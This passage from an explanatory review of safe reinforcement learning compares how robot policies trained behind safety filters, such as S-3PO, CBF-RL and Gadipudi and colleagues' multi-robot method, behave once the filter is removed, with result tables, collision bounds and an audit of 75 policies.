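| Point, 1 pillar | 0.241 | 0.122 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.411 | 0.279 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.663 | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
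| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| Four-legged, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

Plain TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, had no penalty for violations. The "violation penalty" agent was penalized for actual violations, and the algorithm adjusted the penalty's weight during training. Like S-3PO, SCPO limits the largest cost in an episode, but it trains without a filter and counts actual violations. The filter-only agent trained behind the same filter as S-3PO.

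S-3PO had a lower unfiltered cost than the agent trained with a violation penalty in eight of the nine tasks, and a lower cost than SCPO in six. It had almost no violations during training, except on the walker. The filter-only agent had a clearly higher cost than S-3PO in five tasks and a lower one with eight hazards. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

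Filter-only training beat plain TRPO in the first seven tasks but did worse than ordinary training in Snake, the simulated car and the CBF-RL navigation study. The ordinary agents in those studies lost points for collisions, whereas plain TRPO was not penalized for hitting hazards.

The filter failed on the walker. The S-3PO policy had a cost per episode of 0.267 with the filter on and 0.344 with it off, so removing the filter cannot account for most of the unfiltered cost. The filter-only agent on the four-legged robot had a cost of 0.352 with the filter on and 0.383 with it off. Li and colleagues describe their method as having zero training violations, which is not true of the walker.

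In the seven tasks with the point and the swimmer, the filter-only policies triggered the filter on 12% to 35% of steps and the S-3PO policies on 0.6% to 3.8%. But these rates did not predict the unfiltered cost. The filter-only policy needed correcting on 27% of steps with one hazard and had no cost without the filter, while S-3PO needed correcting on 3.4% of steps with eight hazards and had a cost of 0.171. Even at a low rate per step, a long episode usually includes at least one intervention, so the limit from Wagener and colleagues' proof would be close to 100% here. Omitting most of the remaining corrections must have been harmless.

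S-3PO improved safety but reduced return. Compared with filter-only training, its return without the filter was 22% lower in the task with eight pillars and 17% lower on the four-legged robot, though the difference was below 7% in most other tasks.

### What the agent is charged for

A penalty can depend on whether the filter intervened, on how much it changed the action, or on how much danger it averted. These measures can rank the same mistakes differently. Suppose a robot that commands its own acceleration is driving straight at an obstacle, and the filter replaces any unsafe command with straight braking at 1 metre per second squared. With steps of a tenth of a second and the simple index above, the charges are roughly:

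| Proposed command | Any intervention | Squared size of correction | Imaginary cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Swerve sideways at 2, without braking | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Speed up at 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

A fixed penalty punishes braking slightly too gently as harshly as speeding up. It is most misleading when the shield intervenes too readily. In the Evade grid world, for example, a SAILR agent would learn to avoid even the low-risk moves that the shield blocked. The agent would be safe without the shield but might take a much worse route. A shield that intervenes too late is more dangerous because the agent can earn a higher return despite the penalty.

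The size of the correction depends on the filter's replacement action as well as the policy's proposed one. In the table, swerving receives a larger penalty than speeding up, even though swerving brings the robot towards the obstacle more slowly. A filter that made the smallest possible change would keep the sideways part of the swerve command and change the command by only 1. Correction size can also understate danger, because a tiny change in steering may prevent a crash at high speed. The CBF-RL reward partly avoids this by adding the shortfall from the barrier condition to the size of the correction.

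Li and colleagues found that training with the imaginary cost led to a lower rate of violations than training with correction size on the task with four hazards. They ran this comparison only on that task and report it as a plot.

The imaginary cost ranks the three commands by danger, but the ranking is only as accurate as the model and index. A simulator that overestimates braking would make the cost too low, and an overcautious index would make it too high. The cost is also computed only one step ahead, so it can miss a difference between two actions that appears later. And because the constraint applies to the largest cost in an episode, an agent that has already had a cost of 0.2 can repeat mistakes of that size without raising the maximum.

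Hamilton and colleagues planned, but had not yet tested, a method that would give the learner both the executed action with its real result and the blocked action with a predicted result after each intervention. Some filters already compute this prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that were never taken. However, when Hamilton and colleagues trained agents on the executed action alone, without a penalty, the agents lost performance in a two-dimensional docking task when the filter was off.

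## Filters removed from teams of robots

Gadipudi and colleagues trained both the critic and the policy on executed actions in teams of robots, then switched the filter off. The robots still collided in 8% of episodes with a team of 3, and in every episode when the team grew to 16. The researchers traced these collisions to the coverage gap, since the filter had kept dangerous states out of the training data. They closed much of the gap by generating such states and training the policy on the filter's outputs for them.

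### The crossing task and the joint filter

The robots are discs with a radius of 0.15 metres in a 10-by-10-metre arena, with two or four round obstacles that change every episode. In the training layout, they start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 4 metres, and each robot's goal is the opposite point on the circle, so they all head for the middle, where the obstacles are, at the same time. Their top speed is 2 metres per second, and the simulator moves them in steps of 0.05 seconds. Some teams control their velocity and others their acceleration, which is limited to 6 metres per second squared.

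During training, one barrier filter corrects the commands of the whole team by solving a single quadratic program. The program has one condition for each combination of a robot and an obstacle, each combination of a robot and a wall, and each pair of robots. Three robots and four obstacles give 27 conditions, while 20 robots and two obstacles give 310, of which 190 are for pairs of robots.

A pair condition limits how fast two robots may close in on each other. Suppose two velocity-controlled robots propose to drive head-on at 2 metres per second each, with a clearance of 0.6 metres and α = 3 per second. The condition lets them close the gap at no more than 3 · 0.6 = 1.8 metres per second, but their proposed speeds add up to 4, so the filter takes 1.1 off each and both drive at 0.9. If one of them proposed to stand still instead, the filter would let the other drive at 1.9 and make the first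 back away at 0.1. The right correction for one robot therefore depends on the velocity the other proposes.

After training, there is no joint program, and every robot runs its own copy of one shared policy. Each robot receives the position of everything in the arena in the full-observation version, and only of robots and obstacles within 2.5 or 3 metres in the local version. The researchers trained each policy with three random seeds and tested each result in 100 episodes with the filter off. They report the share of episodes with any collision and the share of robots that reached their goals.

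With the filter on, no training run had a collision. The researchers tested the full-observation policies without the filter at regular intervals during training, and early on these policies collided in almost every episode. Their collision rate fell below 20% after 50,000 steps for velocity-controlled robots and 80,000 for acceleration-controlled ones, then stayed near 5% for the last 100,000 of 300,000 steps.

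### Training on executed actions and invented states

The method has two parts. The first is implicit Q-learning, an algorithm designed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Its critic Q estimates the value of executed commands only, and its training target is

r + γ · V(o′)

where o′ is the next observation and V estimates the value of the better commands on record there. To make V lean towards the better ones, the algorithm gives errors a weight of 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below. An ordinary actor-critic learner would use the value of whatever command its policy proposes next, which may be one that no robot ever executed.

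The policy then learns to copy the executed commands, each with a weight proportional to e^(3A), where the advantage A = Q − V measures how much better the command was than expected. A command with an advantage of 1 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. Commands that the filter had corrected have their weights multiplied by a further factor of up to six.

This also saves computing time. A learner that samples its policy's next command would have to pass each sample through the joint filter to learn what the robots would actually do. The researchers estimate that this would require solving 8,192 quadratic programs per simulated step, which would take about three seconds.

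The second part supplies the missing states. At each update, the program draws 256 situations. In 40% of them, it places robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and moving towards it. Another 30% are recorded states, and the rest are recorded states with randomly shifted positions and speeds. In each situation, a simple controller that steers for the goal and bends around obstacles proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the policy trains to give the corrected command. No robot carries out these commands, so the policy can learn about near-collisions without risking any.

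### Removing one component at a time

The researchers tested the parts separately on the hardest training setting, acceleration-controlled robots with local observation. They also ran the same policies with 16 robots. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision and, in brackets, the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
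|---|---|---|
| SAC on proposed actions | 98.3 (100) | 100 (99.7) |
| Executed actions only | 8.0 (99.9) | 100 (99.9) |
| SAC plus invented states | 0.0 (95.4) | 13.0 (99.6) |
| Executed actions plus invented states | 0.0 (93.4) | 7.0 (99.6) |
| Invented states only, no reward | 0.0 (93.2) | 2.0 (92.6) |

The SAC agent trained with the filter as part of its environment and with no penalty when the filter intervened. The reward subtracts 30 points for a collision, but no robot collided while the filter was active. Action aliasing, described by Markgraf and colleagues, explains the collisions after the filter was removed, since the critic could rate driving at another robot at least as highly as the filter's correction. Without the filter, all the robots still reached their goals, evidently by continuing after collisions.

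Training only on executed actions removes this cause, because the learner never assigns a value to a blocked proposal. The remaining 8% come from the coverage gap. A policy that copies safe commands imperfectly drifts slightly off the recorded paths, and near an obstacle this may put it in a state for which it has no example. Sixteen robots form 120 pairs, compared with three pairs for three robots, and the data contain no similarly crowded states.

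The table separates the two causes less clearly than this account suggests. Adding the invented states to SAC also eliminated collisions in the training setting, even though its critic still learned from proposed actions. The direct instruction those states gave about what to do near an obstacle seems to have outweighed the critic's errors. Learning from executed actions helped only with 16 robots, where it lowered the collision rate from 13% to 7%. The difference is 18 episodes in 300, from three training runs per method.

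A policy trained without rewards, only to imitate the filtered controller, collided in 2% of episodes in the larger team, but fewer of its robots reached their goals. Rewards make the robots pursue their goals more strongly, so their safety in a crowd depends on the balance between reward and imitation. Raising the weight on the invented states from 10 to 100 cut the collision rate with 16 robots from 36% to 1.3%. With three robots, as in training, none of these settings had a collision. A designer who tested only three robots would probably have chosen the weight of 10, which brought the most robots to their goals in that test but was the most dangerous setting for the larger team.

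A count of zero also leaves some room. No collision in 300 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

### Safe examples without a reward

Imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's commands, shows the coverage gap more clearly because it involves no critic that could overvalue a blocked action. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) argue that a policy trained behind a shield does not inherit the shield's guarantee. In their experiment with a simulated racing car, the expert controller was fast but left the permitted part of the track in 31 of 120 episodes. With a safety filter running, it had no violations.

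The researchers trained networks to copy the expert with and without a filter, then tested the networks without one. Networks that copied the unfiltered expert had violations in 55 of 360 episodes (15%). Networks that copied the filtered expert had violations in 24 of 360 (7%), even though all their training examples were safe.

Their remedy follows each training step that copies the expert with several that move the network's own commands towards the nearest safe ones. This cut violations to 7 in 720 episodes without slowing the car. Adding a safety penalty to the copying objective did worse, with violations in 5.8% of episodes at the best penalty weight.

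Cao and Borrelli then looked for the source of the improvement. The network drove part of the time during training, so its behaviour affected which states entered the data. They took the final data from a run with safety steps and trained a new network on it by plain copying. The new network had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for a network trained the same way on data from a plain copying run. The safety steps had helped mainly by changing which states the car visited during data collection, and the expert's examples from those states produced a safer policy.

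### Reward penalties in a team

Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with CBF-RL, which penalizes interventions and violations of the barrier condition. The table shows the percentage of episodes with collisions for acceleration-controlled robots without a filter, with goals reached in brackets.

| Robots and obstacles | Observation | Executed actions plus invented states | CBF-RL |
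|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Full | 0.0 (100) | 4.0 (97.3) |
| 1 and 4 | Local | 0.0 (100) | 2.7 (99.0) |
| 3 and 2 | Full | 0.3 (100) | 23.7 (100) |
| 3 and 2 | Local | 0.0 (100) | 22.7 (99.3) |
| 3 and 4 | Full | 8.3 (98.9) | 67.3 (12.4) |
| 3 and 4 | Local | 0.0 (93.4) | 44.0 (11.4) |

One robot trained with CBF-RL did nearly as well as one trained with the new method. Three robots trained with CBF-RL collided in 23% to 67% of episodes, and few arrived when there were four obstacles. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which discourages robots from approaching anything, even though every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. CBF-RL's collision rates were lower for three velocity-controlled robots, between 3% and 21%.

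These figures describe the researchers' own team version of CBF-RL. Yang and colleagues designed and tested the original for single robots and trained with PPO. The team version uses SAC, which did worst in the ablation. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as independent of the learning algorithm, but nobody had checked that for SAC. The researchers tried three penalty weights, with one training run each, and kept the largest because it gave the fewest collisions, so a still larger one might have given fewer. With four obstacles, the team version reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter on, which suggests that training had failed before anyone removed the filter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned penalty could do for a team.

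Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023) had more success with a penalty. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, they trained three wheeled robots to move the centre of their formation to a goal. Each robot had a predictive filter, and the agent lost reward for deviating from the filter's command. They used a version of SAC that stored the proposed action, so aliasing was possible. The penalties shrank over training as the robots learned to propose the actions the filter would have chosen.

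In 1,000 trials per setting, the trained robots had no collisions with the filter on. With it off, they collided in 1.4% of trials in an empty arena and 2.5% among obstacles. Their success rate among obstacles hardly changed, at 96.2% with the filter and 96.0% without it. The failures were timeouts with the filter on, but more than half were collisions with it off. An ordinary multi-agent SAC team trained without a filter collided in 8.9% of trials in the empty arena and 26.3% among obstacles, though its network was also simpler.

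These robots set their own speed and so could stop at once, which makes their task closer to the velocity-controlled crossings. Dawood and colleagues also tested teams of up to eight robots, but only with the filter on. There were no collisions, but the share of trials that timed out rose from 1% with three robots to 30% with eight.

### How far the barrier can fall

Gadipudi and colleagues prove limits on what an unfiltered policy can do, based on how much it violates the filter's condition. For a velocity-controlled robot with clearance h, the shortfall ν is how much the policy's approach rate exceeds the permitted α · h.

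As in the SAILR proof, a filtered and an unfiltered run from the same start can first differ only at a step where the policy violates the filter's condition.

After such a step, the clearance obeys

h(t + 1) ≥ (1 − α · Δt) · h(t) − Δt · ν(t)

where Δt is the length of a step. The inequality is exact even for long steps, because a robot that moves in a straight line past a round obstacle never ends up closer than the linear estimate predicts. With α = 3 and Δt = 0.05, each step multiplies the effect of earlier breaches by 0.85, so about half of it is gone after four steps. Breaches therefore don't add up without limit. If the shortfall never exceeds a value ν̄ and the robot starts in the safe set, then at all times

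h ≥ −ν̄ / α

The filter keeps a margin of 0.075 metres around obstacles, so the robot touches one only if h falls below −0.075. The robot is safe as long as its shortfall stays below 3 · 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second. A robot that always approaches 0.2 metres per second too fast can move 0.067 metres into the margin, which leaves 8 millimetres between it and the obstacle.

Short, large breaches can also cause a collision. A robot at the edge of the margin that drives at the obstacle 0.5 metres per second too fast can hit it in four steps (0.2 seconds). At its full speed of 2 metres per second, it covers 0.1 metres and hits the obstacle in one step.

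The 0.2-metre margin between two robots allows them to exceed the permitted closing speed by up to 0.6 metres per second in total. The researchers show that the robots can divide this allowance without communicating. Each robot treats half of the permitted closing speed as its own limit, and no two robots collide if each exceeds its limit by less than 0.3 metres per second.

The next step connects the shortfall to training. If the policy's command is within a distance e of the filter's answer, and that answer satisfies the condition, the shortfall is at most e for an obstacle and about 1.4e for a pair. The policy's training minimizes this distance, but only in the states the program draws. The last step therefore needs an assumption about coverage: the deployed robots visit no region more than C times as often as the program draws states from it. Then, for each obstacle or other hazard and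 each step,

P(collision) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (α · margin)²

where the average E is over the training states.

For one team of five velocity-controlled robots, this bound is too loose to be useful over a whole episode. The typical shortfall was 0.05 metres per second, and the researchers measured C at no more than 0.83 for obstacles, so the bound is 0.83 · 0.0025 / 0.0506, or about 4% per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, which makes the bound 1,000 times larger, far above 100%. The real collision rate was 0.7% of episodes. To guarantee a rate below 1% of episodes, the typical shortfall would have to be under a millimetre per second.

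The researchers write that the training loss certifies the unfiltered policy's safety. But the loss corresponds to a typical distance of 0.49 metres per second from the filter's outputs, about ten times the shortfall of 0.05. The distance is larger because a robot can differ from the filter harmlessly, for instance by passing an obstacle on the other side. With 0.49 in place of 0.05, the bound exceeds 100% for a single step.

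For acceleration-controlled robots, the proof has an extra term that depends on step length. In a simulated worst case, this effect cost a robot sweeping past an obstacle 0.08 to 0.10 metres of clearance, nearly all of its 0.1-metre margin. The researchers therefore rely on measurement for these robots, which include all those in the ablation.

### The audit of 75 policies

To check the theory, the researchers ran 75 trained policies, 21 controlling velocity and 54 controlling acceleration, for 100 unfiltered episodes each. They recorded the shortfall and clearance for every condition at every step. The link from distance to shortfall held in all 68 million cases. The clearance inequality held in all 28 million cases for velocity-controlled robots, and each of their 724 collisions followed a run of shortfalls large enough to use up the margin.

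These inequalities are theorems, so a violation would have meant a mistake in the proof or the program. The relation between training loss and collisions is an empirical finding, because the bounds are too loose to imply it. Among the 21 velocity-controlled policies, the rank correlation between the two was 0.86, where 1 would mean that they put the policies in the same order. The table shows some of these policies.

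| Policy | Robots and obstacles | Distance from the filter's answers (loss) | Shortfall when deployed (m/s) | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, local observation | 5 and 4 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| The same policy in a larger team | 16 and 2 | 0.012 | 0.17 | 16.3% |
| Full method, full observation | 5 and 4 | 0.060 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| Full method, full observation | 8 and 4 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 10.7% |
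| Full method, full observation | 3 and 8 | 0.327 | 0.26 | 98.0% |
| SAC only | 3 and 4 | 0.938 | 0.13 | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 3 and 4 | 1.459 | 0.04 | 22.0% |

The typical shortfall is a poor predictor of collision rates when the policies behave very differently. CBF-RL had the smallest typical shortfall in the table but still collided in 22% of episodes. Its robots mostly kept away from everything, which lowered the average, but a few bad steps are enough to cause a collision. SAC and the eight-robot team had the same typical shortfall, but their collision rates were 100% and 10.7%, respectively.

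The loss depends on the states the program draws in training, so it was the same for the local policy in teams of 5 and 16 robots, although the collision rate rose from 0.7% to 16.3% between the two.

### Where the collisions happened

With three robots and four obstacles, the full-observation policies collided in 7% to 8% of episodes, always with obstacles. Most of these collisions happened in narrow gaps between two obstacles, where the robots cut inside the safety margin. The local policies waited instead, so they had no collisions, but 5% to 7% of their robots did not reach their goals. The filter itself brought only 95% of robots to their goals in this setting, so some of the scenes had no good route.

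More obstacles made this much worse. The full-observation policy in the table that trained with eight obstacles collided in 98% of its episodes, even though its training included the invented states. This result comes from a single training run, but the method's record of no collisions in 1,800 episodes covers only local observation with at most three robots and four obstacles.

Crowding also led to collisions. Policies trained with three acceleration-controlled robots and local observation were tested in teams of up to 20, with two obstacles. There were no collisions with up to eight robots. When the robots had random starts and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1% up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% at 20. When they all crossed the middle at once, collisions began beyond 12 robots. Most collisions were with obstacles rather than other robots, which fits the smaller margin around obstacles,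 since a robot that gives way to its neighbours has little room for error on the obstacle side.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes one reason crowded crossings are hard even with a filter. In its simulations of air taxis, which cannot stop in flight, two taxis avoided each other when their starting state made this possible. When a third joined, each pair could still have avoided each other in isolation, but the manoeuvre that avoided one taxi led towards the other, and they came closer than the required separation. A robot that sets its velocity directly can escape this conflict by standing still, but one with momentum cannot always do so.

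Choi and colleagues kept their filter on, so their results don't measure the effect of removing it. But the invented states for acceleration-controlled robots include some in which no permitted acceleration can prevent a breach of the condition. In such a state the filter may have no safe output, which matters for a policy that learns from the filter's outputs.

Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies in simulation with three robots, then used them without a filter to fly three or five Crazyflie drones through scaled-down crossings. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, the only one with the obstacles in a tight row, two drones met in the central opening and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched.
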